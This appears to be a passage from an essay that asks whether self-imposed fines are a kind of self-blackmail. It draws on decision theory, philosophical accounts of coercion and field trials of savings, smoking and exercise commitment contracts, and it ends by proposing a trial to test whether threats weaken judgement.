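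It applies less well to the calculation over 100 days. On the first day, the woman compares 197 with 0, using the present-biased preferences she has then. No calmer self gives her orders, and each later self can do a similar sum and agree. She also doesn't threaten anyone. Ziz's commanded self obeyed because disobeying would have destroyed the file, whereas this woman works because she wants the results of always working.

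A policy can also allow for what later selves learn, which Ziz's file did not. An open-minded agent in Ziz's place at graduate school could have dropped her thesis, but only if she saw her reluctance as something new rather than a temptation her policy already covered.

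## Would an agent that refuses blackmail refuse its own threats?

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent who chooses by policy resists blackmail. If a self-imposed fine is a kind of blackmail, such an agent should presumably resist that too. A LessWrong commenter argued this in 2024, in a discussion of apps that take people's money when they miss a goal. The commenter treated the mind as a collection of parts and held that a penalty is a threat if one part arranges it purely to coerce another. Many decision theories advise ignoring threats, because people who always do so receive fewer of them.

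Gauthier's argument about failed threats concerned whether the woman in the running example would carry out her own threat. Here a friend holds the money and will certainly collect it, so the question is whether she should give in.

### Threats and warnings

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay shaped the modern philosophical debate about coercion. According to the simplified list of his conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a man coerces a woman out of doing something if he aims to stop her, he credibly tells her that he will make doing it worse for her than not doing it, and she refrains partly for that reason.

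Suppose the woman in the running example has left a fine of 3 with her friend, and the next day she does the task. Her earlier self wanted to stop her from skipping it. Her later self knows about the fine, believes it would be enforced, and works partly to avoid it. All of Nozick's conditions hold, provided that one person can be both coercer and coerced. If she skipped the task and paid, her earlier self would only have attempted coercion, because on Nozick's account coercion has to succeed.

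*Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, points out that a successful bluff can coerce someone who was in fact free to act. But when the woman threatens herself, she can hardly bluff, because when the day comes she usually remembers whether the friend has the money.

Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. An employer may tell his workers that he will close the factory if they vote for a union. He is warning them if he would prefer to close a unionized factory and says so only to inform them, but threatening them if he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing in order to influence the vote. Similarly, a student who reminds herself that she will fail her exam unless she studies is warning herself. If she also arranges to lose $30 for each day she doesn't study, she is threatening herself, because she set up the loss only to make not studying worse.

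The legal scholar Einer Elhauge uses a similar distinction in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016). He argues that a threat to do something lawful is unlawfully coercive only when it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not have happened if threats had been impossible. The woman's fine is clearly contrived, since she would have no other reason to give up the money.

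This helps with the comparison that Beeminder users drew between their pledges and grades, contracts and parking tickets. Grades and contracts are closer to warnings, because a teacher would fail a lazy student even if he had never mentioned it beforehand, and an employer has his own reasons to stop paying someone who has stopped coming to work. A parking fine, like the woman's, exists largely to deter people. But few philosophers think that coercion is always wrong, since a society could hardly manage without some of it. So the users can accept that their pledges are threats and still deny that there is anything wrong with them.

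### Compared with what?

Threats and offers can have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell them apart, Nozick compares the proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than this baseline. A robber makes a threat because people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt. A travel agent's proposal is an offer, since a customer who refuses it just goes without a holiday, as people who don't pay for one normally do.

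On the day of the task, the woman's worse outcome is skipping it and paying the fine, which is worth −3 to her. Skipping would be worth 0 without the fine, so she faces a threat. The evening before, she compared the whole arrangement with having none and expected to get 2 instead of 0, so the fine looked like a service worth paying for. Both comparisons are correct, but Nozick's test uses the recipient's position, and the recipient is her later self.

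The baseline may shift if the arrangement lasts long enough. After three years of fines, paying for a lapse is normal for her. Nozick faced the same difficulty with a slave whose owner beats him regularly and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. On the day, the woman would also prefer a baseline without fines, but it is less clear that she is morally entitled to one.

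*Coercion* (2026), a companion handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, explains why he distrusts the normal course of events as a baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is making them a poorer offer, not threatening them.

Alan Wertheimer defines coercion in moral terms. He counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. The woman's fine seems to fail both conditions. She has no right against herself to still have the money on Friday, since she could have spent it on dinner on Thursday. She can also reasonably pay the 3 and stay at home. A doctor in Denver who would lose his licence had no such easy alternative.

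Beeminder describes a former competitor that used literal self-blackmail. Users gave the company embarrassing photographs and permission to post them on Facebook if they didn't get things done. A sufficiently embarrassing photograph might leave someone no reasonable choice but to do the work. Whether posting it would wrong her depends on how much her earlier permission still counts.

### Consent and shared losses

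The woman arranged her own fine, so unlike a blackmail victim, she consented to the threat. But people can usually withdraw their consent, and a commitment device is useful only if somebody ignores the withdrawal. *Binding the Self* (2023), a paper in *Ethics*, considers contracts in which one person authorizes another to hold her to her earlier intentions, even if she later objects. It argues that she has the authority to sign such a contract only if, when she later objects, her original wishes still express her values better than the objection does.

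By this standard, the woman can consent to a fine for skipping a task on behalf of her later self if that self will still care about the task's benefit, but not otherwise. Her signature looks the same in both cases, so the friend who holds the money may not know which case applies.

A second difference from ordinary blackmail is that the threatener bears the loss too. In 1984, Parfit made this part of his definition of a threat. When someone says he will do something unless another person complies, Parfit called the statement a warning if the act would be worse only for the other person, and a threat if it would be worse for both of them. The woman's fine is a threat in this sense, because the person who set it would also pay it.

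A better reason for treating her case differently is who benefits when the threat works. A blackmailer gains the money that the victim loses. When the woman gives in to the threat of her fine, she loses 6 and gains 10 the next day, and no one else gets anything. Giving in leaves her 4 better off overall, whereas refusing and paying the fine would leave her 3 worse off.

### Why nobody blackmails a known refuser

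The case for refusing threats depends only on what the threatener expects, not on anybody's rights. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a problem called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

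A victim who has received the letter seems to be choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore pay. The blackmailer can foresee this, which is why she threatens them. Before the letter arrived, either of them would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A functional decision theorist refuses to pay without having committed herself in advance. If she received the letter, she would reason that the blackmailer would target her and she would lose $1,000 if her way of deciding led her to pay, but that he would never have started the program if it led her to refuse. She would therefore refuse, and because the blackmailer knows this, the letter never arrives.

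Suppose instead that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of refusers. A policy of refusing then costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is still less than $1,000. The functional decision theorist refuses even if she knows that the blackmailer has made this mistake about her and that the information will come out. If the error rate were 0.11 per cent, the policy would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay.

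She refuses because the blackmailer acts on predictions of her response, not out of pride. If the letter would arrive whatever she was disposed to do, being disposed to refuse would save her nothing, and she should pay the $1,000.

### The refuser's bad luck

Parfit's story of the man, the bomb and the coconut shows how refusing threats can end in disaster when the threatener fails to predict the refusal. The man could not escape slavery by killing the woman who threatened him, because her bomb would explode unless she regularly dialled a secret number. But once she could see that he ignored all threats, she had no reason to make any. Then she forgot this for a moment and threatened him, and when he ignored the threat, she blew them both up.

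Parfit agreed that the man was right to become a threat-ignorer, because the risk was small and he would almost certainly escape slavery. But Parfit denied that this made it rational to ignore the last threat, when doing so was disastrous for the man and helped nobody. The man had to convince himself that ignoring threats is always rational. It was rational for him to acquire that belief, but the belief could still be false. Parfit pointed out that if a theory of rationality implied that people should make themselves believe the Earth was flat, this would not make the Earth flat.

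Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with Parfit about which disposition the man should have had, but they disagree about what he should do once he has been threatened. Parfit thinks he should hand over the coconut, because nothing he does at that point can undo the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares think that someone who would hand it over in that situation was never really a refuser, and that a good enough predictor would have known this and gone on threatening him.

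Parfit's judgement of the act is hard to reject, since the man can see that he is about to die for a coconut. But the other side also has a point, because the man would still be a slave if he had planned to make an exception whenever a threat was real.

### Refusing one's own fine

The earlier self in the running example also has to predict whether her threat will work. If she sets an immediate fine of 3 and her later self gives in, the evening is worth 2 to her. If her later self refuses, she skips the task and pays, which is worth 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5 the evening before. Let p be the probability that her later self gives in. Setting the fine is worthwhile if

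2p > 1.5(1 − p)

which means when p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

So the later self has some power over the earlier one. On the day, giving in is worth −1 to the later self, refusing is worth −3, and skipping with no fine in place is worth 0. If the earlier self expects a refusal, she sets no fine, and the later self gets 0 instead of −1. The later self doesn't have to refuse every time, because the fine still wouldn't be worthwhile if she gave in two times out of five.

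The earlier self may still set a fine by mistake. If she does so with probability e, a later self who always refuses can expect −3e, which is better than −1 as long as e is below one third. A larger fine makes refusing more dangerous, but the earlier self then has to be more confident that the threat will work.

| Immediate fine | The earlier self sets it if the chance of compliance is above | The later self gains by refusing if the chance of a mistaken fine is below |
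|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% | 67% |
| 3 | 43% | 33% |
| 8 | 67% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 93% | 2% |

The victim of Mechanical Blackmail should refuse only if mistakes are rarer than one in a thousand, because she would lose a thousand times what the blackmailer demands. The woman's possible loss is only three times the burden of doing the task on the day, so she can tolerate many more mistakes. If the LessWrong commenter is right that a part of the mind can refuse threats, small fines should be the easiest to refuse.

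A mistaken fine of 3 is a milder version of the coconut case. In her enthusiasm, the earlier self forgets how stubborn her later self is, and the later self loses 3 on principle when she could have lost 1. The same stubbornness would end the career of a patient at the Denver clinic.

### A single task or a task every day

To refuse in this way, the later self has to choose a policy, not just an act. Once the fine is in place, refusing leaves her 2 worse off than giving in. She refuses anyway because she reasons that she would be better off if her earlier self expected her to refuse.

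Someone who can do that can also apply it to her work. If the same task comes up every day, she can compare the policies of always working and always skipping, and the earlier calculation over 100 days heavily favoured working. In a similar example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a woman values getting fit at $1,000,000, but she hates exercise and values each gym visit she skips at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits. A causal decision theorist never goes, because no single visit is necessary or sufficient to get her future selves to go. A functional decision theorist, who also refuses to pay the blackmailer, sees that next week's decision will be just like this week's, so she goes without anyone threatening her.

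| How the later self decides | A single task | A task every day |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the fine as given and compares today's outcomes | Gives in to the fine | Gives in to the fine |
| Chooses a policy by the day's preferences | Refuses the fine and skips | Works without a fine |
| Chooses a policy by the evening's preferences | Works without a fine | Works without a fine |

Anyone who hopes to use threats on a perfectly rational later self faces a dilemma. If she judges a single day by that day's preferences, she does better by refusing the fine, but if she judges whole policies, she wants the work done and doesn't need the fine. The fine is useful only in the top row, against someone who takes it as given.

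The commenter's conclusion is true in only one of the six cases, a single task judged by the day's preferences. In that case the earlier and later selves want different things, and the later self can get what she wants. But she regrets it the next day, when she doesn't have the 10 that the task would have brought her.

A shopkeeper might refuse to pay a gangster so that the gangster leaves him alone in future. The woman doesn't have this reason to defy a fine, because she wants her earlier selves to keep setting fines for later tasks. Suppose ten more tasks lie ahead, each with its own fine. If she gives in today and on each later day, she gets −1 + 10 × 2 = 19 by today's reckoning. If she refuses today and her earlier selves then give up on fines, she pays 3 now and her later selves skip everything, so she gets −3. She would like an exemption for today only, since she is the one making the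 threats for all the other days.

*Self-Blackmail and Alternatives* describes binding one's future self as confused at the level of decision theory. This is roughly right for an agent that can stick to its policies, but most people can't do so reliably.

### Later selves who cannot refuse

The LessWrong commenter raised this point too. The part of a person that wants to stay in bed, watch Netflix and eat crisps probably doesn't care much about abstract planning. It is unlikely to accept a loss now to be the kind of agent that nobody threatens. It prefers −1 to −3, so it gets up. The fine works because the later self is too impulsive to refuse it, and that impulsiveness was the reason for setting it.

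A later self may be too impulsive to refuse threats on principle but still cunning enough to evade them. The Denver patient with the rubber bag was trying to cheat the test, not to show his psychiatrist that threats were useless against him. An earlier self probably has more to fear from this kind of cheating than from principled refusal.

Uncertainty about whether they will give in can explain why people threaten later selves who won't obey, but it doesn't make those threats work. If the earlier self thinks there is an even chance that she will give in, she sets the fine of 3 and expects to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. If she is in fact determined to refuse, she loses 1.5 each time until she learns that she won't give in.

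Personal rules of the kind Ainslie described are harder to refuse, because what the woman fears is partly bad news about herself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a second blackmail problem, which involves bad news. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Paying would be good news, because it would mean the house is sound, but it would not change whether the house has termites, so she should refuse.

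A person who does her task only to reassure herself that her will is strong seems to make the same mistake as someone who pays for the letter. But in Bénabou and Tirole's model, her reassurance can lead her to sign up for another week's work. If she were going to sign up anyway, her effort would bring her only good news about her will.

### When the later self has changed her mind

So far the later self has still cared about the benefit of the task. Suppose instead that the woman set up her fines to make herself practise the piano, and has since lost interest in playing. The burden of practising is still 6, but the benefit has dropped from 10 to 4. On the day, practising is worth −6 + 0.5 × 4 = −4 to her, and it would be worth −2 even without present bias. She won't want to practise even if she considers her whole life and every policy open to her.

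This resolves the dilemma, because judging whole policies no longer makes her want what her earlier self wanted. Thoma (2016), in *Negotiating with Myself*, explains why the usual appeal to cooperation between selves fails here. Thoma used to dislike driving, came to like it, and dropped any plans to avoid it. Someone who cooperates with her earlier self is cooperating with a person who has since changed her mind. If a neighbour once did her a favour but now despises her and wants nothing to do with her, neither fairness nor self-interest requires her to force help on the neighbour in return.

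An earlier self who fines a later self for abandoning the piano comes closest to being a real blackmailer, since she demands something the later self doesn't want in the short or long term. Yet refusing may not protect the later self, because the earlier self did not know that her interests would change. If she thought there was a one in five chance that they would, and expected to give in to the fine if they didn't, setting it was worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3 to her, even if she was certain that a changed self would refuse. She would therefore have set it anyway.

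The size of the fine then matters more than any policy of refusal. If the fine is 3, the woman pays it and doesn't practise the piano, because −3 is better than the −4 she would get from practising. If it is 8, she practises an instrument she no longer cares about. A right to cancel with a week's notice, as on Beeminder, limits her loss to a few days' fines, whereas a reputation for refusing threats would not have stopped her from setting the fines.

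### Punishing oneself for giving in to others

Threats against oneself can also protect a person from other people's threats. The philosopher Alexander Pruss imagines that John will blackmail Patrick only if he predicts that Patrick will pay. Patrick could adopt a policy of never paying, but once the demand arrived, he would do better to pay. John can foresee that, so the policy doesn't deter him.

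In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, Pruss (2015) supposes that Patrick can lower the value to himself of any outcome but can never raise it again. He might do this by building robots that will zap him painfully in certain situations, or by making commitments that it would be bad for him to break. Patrick makes paying John, his blackmailer, worse than refusing. John sees that Patrick no longer has any reason to pay and leaves him alone, so Patrick never suffers the punishment.

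In Mechanical Blackmail, paying costs Patrick $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,000,000, so the punishment for paying would have to exceed $999,000. Suppose he sets it at $1,100,000. If a demand still arrives, he could get himself to pay by attaching a large enough punishment to refusing. But paying would then cost him $1,101,000, more than the $1,000,000 he would have lost by refusing, so he has no reason to do it. This argument requires that he can only lower the values of outcomes. If he could raise them, he would cancel the punishment as soon as the letter came, and John would know it.

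Pruss concludes that even a perfectly rational agent can have good reason to set up self-punishments. This counts against Ziz's claim that people who threaten themselves are practising being blackmailed. Patrick obeys his own threat, so nobody else can threaten him. Functional decision theorists would say that he doesn't need the robot because he could simply refuse blackmail, but a causal decision theorist can't do that, and neither can most people who are being blackmailed.

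A commenter on the post suggested that people already have something like Patrick's power, since they feel guilty when they break commitments and others think less of them. Pruss replied that he meant something simpler, that breaking a commitment makes a person's life go worse whatever anyone feels about it. Either effect could stop someone from giving in to a small demand. But few people would feel $999,000 worth of guilt about paying $1,000 to save themselves from ruin, so against a serious blackmailer Patrick would need the robot, or a solicitor holding a very large deposit. If he used a solicitor, the blackmailer could try to get the solicitor to release him.

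## Does the earlier self know better? Theory and field trials

Patrick's robot helps him only if he was right, when he built it, that he shouldn't pay. Any penalty on a later self depends on a similar judgement. Reeves trusted the earlier self to make that judgement because he thought immediate temptation compromised the later one. Ziz thought the later self could know things that the earlier one did not, as hers had in graduate school.

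On most days, the woman in the running example may be avoiding a task she would be glad to have done, but she may occasionally have a good reason to skip it. Whether she should bind herself depends on how often she has a good reason and how the penalty affects her on those days.

### Ordinary days and bad days

Suppose the task costs her 6 on ordinary days, as before, but 14 on a share q of days. The evening before, she can't tell which kind of day is coming. The benefit is 10 either way, so on a bad day the task is worth

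0.5 × (10 − 14) = −2

by the evening's reckoning, and even her earlier self would want to skip it if she knew. With no commitment at all, she skips every day and gets 0.

A rigid bond would make her do the task whatever happened. It gains her 2 on ordinary days and loses her 2 on bad ones, so on average it is worth

2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q

which is positive if q is below 1/2.

An immediate fine of 3 leaves her a way out. On an ordinary day she does the task, because −1 is better than −3. On a bad day doing it is worth −14 + 5 = −9, so she skips it and pays. From the evening before, that payment costs her 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the fine is worth

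2(1 − q) − 1.5q = 2 − 3.5q

which is positive if q is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The fine does better than the bond because she would rather lose 3 than struggle through a task that costs 14.

A fine of 10 has no such advantage. On a bad day, doing the task (−9) is better than paying the fine (−10), so she does the task, as she would under the bond. A fine of 8 is worse still, because she pays it on bad days. Judged from the evening before, paying is a loss of 4, twice the loss from doing the task.

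| Immediate fine | What she does on a bad day | Value of a bad day, on the evening before | Worth having if the share of bad days is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Skips and pays | −0.75 | 73% |
| 3 | Skips and pays | −1.5 | 57% |
| 8 | Skips and pays | −4 | 33% |
| 10 | Does the task | −2 | 50% |

The smallest fine in the table leaves little room for error, even though it looks best. If her β is 0.4 on the day instead of 0.5, an ordinary task is worth −6 + 4 = −2 to her. A fine of 1.5 is then too small, so she skips the task and pays the fine every day.

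These calculations all use her evening valuation. Valuing her life as a whole would give the same limits on q, because β halves every term. But by her preferences on the day, the task is worth −1 at best, and no fine is worth having. An earlier self can therefore use the calculations to allow for her ignorance, but only if she assumes that her own ranking is the right one to use.

### How much choice to leave

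Most decisions involve more than doing a task or skipping it. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a person who will have to divide her money between spending now and saving for later. She doesn't yet know how badly she will need to spend, and nobody else will be able to check when she finds out, so she can't write a contract that depends on her need. She has to decide in advance which amounts to rule out.

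Suppose she has 100, and her need to spend is 1 in an ordinary month and 2 in the worst possible month. With a standard utility function (her need times the logarithm of the amount spent, plus the logarithm of the amount saved), her earlier self wants to spend 50 in an ordinary month and 67 in the worst one. With a β of 0.5, her later self wants to spend 67 in an ordinary month and 80 in the worst one.

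A later self who asks for 60 may be giving in to temptation, but her earlier self would have approved that much in a bad enough month. No need that could arise would justify 75, or anything else above 67, so her earlier self loses nothing by ruling those amounts out. Amador and colleagues prove that the best limit is even lower when her need can take any value within some range. The best arrangement always includes a minimum amount of saving, which rises as temptation gets stronger.

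For many common patterns of need, she should impose only that minimum. For others, she does better by also forbidding some intermediate amounts, and sometimes by burning money, which means attaching a pure loss to a choice. A fine paid on a bad day is such a loss. The woman in the running example has to use a fine because she can only do the task or skip it, so there is no intermediate amount at which to set a limit.

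How much choice she should keep depends on how large the surprises are compared with the temptation. If only two levels of need are possible and β is 0.5, Amador and colleagues' result implies that she should leave herself no choice unless the greater need is more than twice the lesser. With a milder bias, she should keep some choice even when the surprises are smaller.

She can also do better if someone can check her excuse. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared analyse a principal who sets limits for a better-informed agent biased towards doing too much. If the cost of checking is low enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. The agent can do as he likes within the limit, or ask for a check and then do what the facts justify. In the running example, suppose a doctor's note costs the woman 1 on the day and excuses her from the fine.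 Judged from the evening before, a bad day then costs her 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the arrangement is worth having if q is below 80 per cent. The note would be useless to her if it cost more than the fine.

She could also find out more before she commits. Beeminder follows what it calls the principle of delayed commitment, that people shouldn't commit to a course of action until they have to. It encourages new users to start with a flat path, which requires nothing of them, and to make it steeper once they have some data. If the woman recorded her days for a month, she would have a fair idea whether q was nearer to 10 per cent or 60. She would go without any benefit of a fine during that month.

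None of this quite addresses Ziz's complaint. In the savings model, the two selves agree about how urgent a need is and disagree only about how much the future matters. Ziz thought her earlier self had been acting on too few of her goals. A person in that position doesn't know what she has left out, so she can't assign it a probability and set the fine accordingly.

### A locked savings account

A person can follow the minimum-savings rule without a threat by putting part of her money into an account that she cannot touch until later. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested such an account with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on Mindanao in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or a sum of money and could withdraw nothing until they had reached it. The bank paid the same 4 per cent interest as on its ordinary accounts, so clients earned no extra interest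 for accepting the restriction. It would release the money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client provided proof.

The researchers surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients. The bank then offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group offered the account than in a control group. That was about 80 per cent of what the clients had held at the start, though the estimate was imprecise and barely distinguishable from zero.

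Bank staff visited a third group and urged them to save more in their ordinary accounts. The average difference in savings between this group and the one offered the new account could have been chance, but a few large savers can distort an average. Clients offered the new account were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all than clients in the third group.

After a year, half of the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The lock prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits. Clients who had chosen a target sum had a reason to keep depositing, since they could not get their money back until they reached it, but only 6 of those 62 accounts had reached their target by then.

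The trial also gives some evidence of what the later selves thought. During the year, 110 of the accounts with a date matured, and clients left the money in 109 of them. This suggests that they agreed with the earlier self's plan, though it may also reflect inertia, especially among people with 100 pesos in the account. Nobody had used the emergency clause after six months, but this is also hard to interpret. Emergencies may have been rare, or the people who had them may have had too little in the account to be worth withdrawing.

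Opening such an account isn't proof of present bias either. Ashraf and colleagues had asked people to choose between hypothetical sums at different dates. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. Among men, the difference was small and could have been chance. Some clients may have wanted to keep money away from their relatives rather than from themselves.

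Ashraf and colleagues compare their account with Save More Tomorrow, a plan by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi in which American employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Employees can cancel by filling in one form, yet those in the plan went from saving 3.5 per cent of their income to 13.6 per cent over 40 months. Thaler and Benartzi did not assign employees to the plan at random, so keen savers may explain part of the rise. Still, the trouble of filling in a form seems to have been enough to keep most of them from cancelling, without any penalty.

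### Smokers who staked their own money

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to test a contract much closer to self-blackmail. A smoker paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back without interest. If he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave all of it to charity.

Bank staff approached smokers in the street and enrolled 2,000 in the study. They offered the contract to 781, chosen at random, and 83 (11 per cent) signed. An employee visited most signers every week to collect a deposit. By the end of the six months, the average stake had reached about 550 pesos ($11), which was roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what a signer would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

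About two thirds of the signers failed. Some of those who passed may have abstained for only a few days, since they knew the test date in advance. The researchers therefore relied on a surprise test a year after the start, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers whom the bank had offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how one counts people who missed the test. Their pass rate was about a third higher than the control group's.

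The contract itself probably achieved less than that. In the largest of the study's three waves, the bank offered it to 515 people. If everyone who missed the test was still smoking, 11.5 per cent of them had stopped after a year, compared with 8.5 per cent of the control group, a difference of about 15 people. But only 49 had signed, and nine of those passed. Even if all nine stopped because of the threat, it can't explain the rest of the difference, which came from people who had turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. Chance could also have produced a difference of this size.

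It is also unclear whether the money mattered most to the smokers who did sign. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary of the trial by a network of poverty researchers, notes that the weekly visits may have mattered too. About 12 per cent of smokers signed when the offer included visits, but only 4 per cent did when they had to go to the bank themselves. A smoker who expects a weekly visit from a collector has someone to witness whether he keeps his commitment, as well as money at stake.

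The signers were too optimistic. Before they heard about the contract, 74 per cent of them had predicted that they would quit within six months, but only about a third passed the test. Of those who later refused the contract, 48 per cent had predicted that they would quit.

Yet signing may still have been sensible. The people who failed had mostly stopped making deposits by the halfway point, and they lost an average of 277 pesos, about $5.50. The average loss across everyone who signed was less than $4. A smoker who badly wants to quit could reasonably pay that for a slightly better chance. Some of those who failed also reported spending less on cigarettes for a while.

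### Buyers who misjudge themselves

Other trials went worse for the participants. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) studied low-income savers in the Philippines who signed up to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Savings at the bank rose on average, but 55 per cent of those who signed broke the contract and paid the penalty. John attributes the defaults to people who know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it, and so choose too small a penalty. The woman with a fine of 1.5 made the same mistake, because her β was lower than she expected.

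Jie Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, found a worse outcome among people with high blood pressure in rural India. They offered patients contracts that committed them to visit a doctor for preventive care. Many patients bought some versions of the contract, but the contracts had no detectable effect on visits or health. A substantial number of patients paid for the commitment and never went. They knew they needed help with self-control but underestimated how much.

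*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Mariana Carrera and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on whether people who buy commitment contracts know what they want. The researchers offered 1,248 gym members contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less. Many accepted the contracts to exercise more and did so, but about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. Present bias might lead someone to want a penalty for staying at home, but it can hardly make the same person want a penalty for going. Some of them must have misunderstood the offers, agreed to please the experimenters or chosen more or less at random.

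Carrera and colleagues also gave some members information that made them more aware of how much people overestimate their future visits. This reduced demand for the contracts, when it should have increased demand if buyers were mostly people who understood their own weakness. So buying a penalty is poor evidence that the buyer has correctly predicted how her later self will behave. Carrera and colleagues estimate that their contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have been a better way to get the same amount of exercise.

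Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor (2015) found more encouraging results among employees of a large American company. Paying people to use the company gym for four weeks had only a small lasting effect. The effect was larger, and still detectable several years later, when employees could also stake their own money on continuing afterwards. These employees had just spent a month finding out what regular exercise was like, so they knew more about what they were committing to than most people do. The MBA students in an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) also knew their task well. Of 51 students, 37 gave themselves binding deadlines for their coursework. The deadlines improved their work, though the students did not always choose the best dates.

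Laura Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, compared financial stakes with ordinary appointments for men in Malawi who were at risk of HIV and might want a test. Many of the men who staked their own money on getting tested didn't go, and lost it. An appointment with no penalty for missing it raised testing substantially. It gives a man a time and a place, and perhaps a feeling that somebody expects him. If he learns that morning that his child is ill, he can stay at home without a penalty.

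Reviews of the health trials report small effects. In a 2019 review, R. Sheridan and colleagues combined three trials of weight-loss commitments, with 409 participants, and found that people who made commitments lost about 1.5 kilograms more in the short term. A 2023 review by K. Berkemeyer and colleagues covered a wider range of behavioural methods for getting people to exercise and found small gains that disappeared after the programmes ended. In most trials, between 10 and 30 per cent of people accept a commitment contract, so even a contract that works well for those who accept it has little effect on the average person offered one.

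### What a failed contract can mean

A trial can show that a penalty changed what people did, and comparing their forecasts with their conduct can show that they failed to foresee how they would behave, but neither can show that they were wrong to break their commitments. When a man in John's study misses a deposit, he may have spent the money on beer or on his daughter's medicine, and the bank records both as a default. In terms of the running example, the researchers see how often people pay the fine but not how many of those days were bad ones.

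Researchers could narrow this gap by asking people why they defaulted, or by giving some of them the right to cancel with a week's notice and seeing who uses it. Few people would cancel a week ahead just to escape a momentary temptation. The results would give a rough estimate of q.

The researchers would still have to decide which ranking to judge success by. The savings trials measured how much people saved, which is what the earlier self wanted, but not what the later selves went without. About half of the clients in Ashraf and colleagues' trial were saving for a celebration, such as a fiesta or a graduation, and a client who skipped meat for a month to host a bigger one was not obviously better off. Researchers could ask her a year later whether she was glad she had done it. But her answer would only add her view at one more moment, after her memory of going without had faded, and someone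 would still have to argue that this view should settle the matter.

### How to test whether threats weaken judgement

Ziz's claim that people who threaten themselves get worse at making decisions is different because it predicts something observable, as does Bénabou and Tirole's argument that outside control can weaken later self-restraint. The smoking and gym trials are slight evidence against both, because their effects lasted after the penalties ended. But no trial described here measured judgement, and a person can stay off cigarettes out of habit without getting any better or worse at making decisions.

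A suitable trial would randomly assign people who had already signed up to fine themselves over their daily work to one of three groups for six months. The first would face real fines. The second would have the same goals, reminders and records but no money at stake. The third would earn rewards as large as the first group's fines. The third group is needed because Ziz objects specifically to threats, whereas Bénabou and Tirole's argument also applies to rewards.

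All the penalties and rewards would then stop. A month later, the researchers would offer everyone a new paid project of ten sessions. After the fourth session, they would tell half of each group, truthfully, that the remaining sessions would take three times as long as planned for the same pay, so finishing would be a mistake. The other half would find the sessions dull but as long as promised, so quitting would be a mistake. The researchers would need to count both kinds of mistake, because someone who always persists would look admirable if they counted only how many people finished.

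If Ziz is right, people in the first group should finish the bad project more often than those in the other two. If Bénabou and Tirole are right, the first and third groups should be less willing to take on a demanding project at all. This effect should appear mainly among people who began with moderate confidence in their own will, so the researchers would have to measure confidence at the start. They could also add a short game for real money, in which another player threatens to destroy part of both players' earnings unless he gets a larger share, and see whether the people who had been fining themselves give in more readily.

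Starting with people who had already signed up would keep the trial to a practical size. With about 400 people in each group facing the bad project, the trial would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who finished it. If the researchers randomized only the offer of a fine, as in the smoking trial, and 11 per cent of people accepted, the same effect on those who accepted would be a rise of only about 1 percentage point across everyone offered the fine. They would then need about 33,000 people in each group.

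The fines would also have to cover about as much of a person's working life as Ziz's file did. If gym fines turned out not to harm people's judgement, Ziz could fairly reply that nobody had tested what she did.
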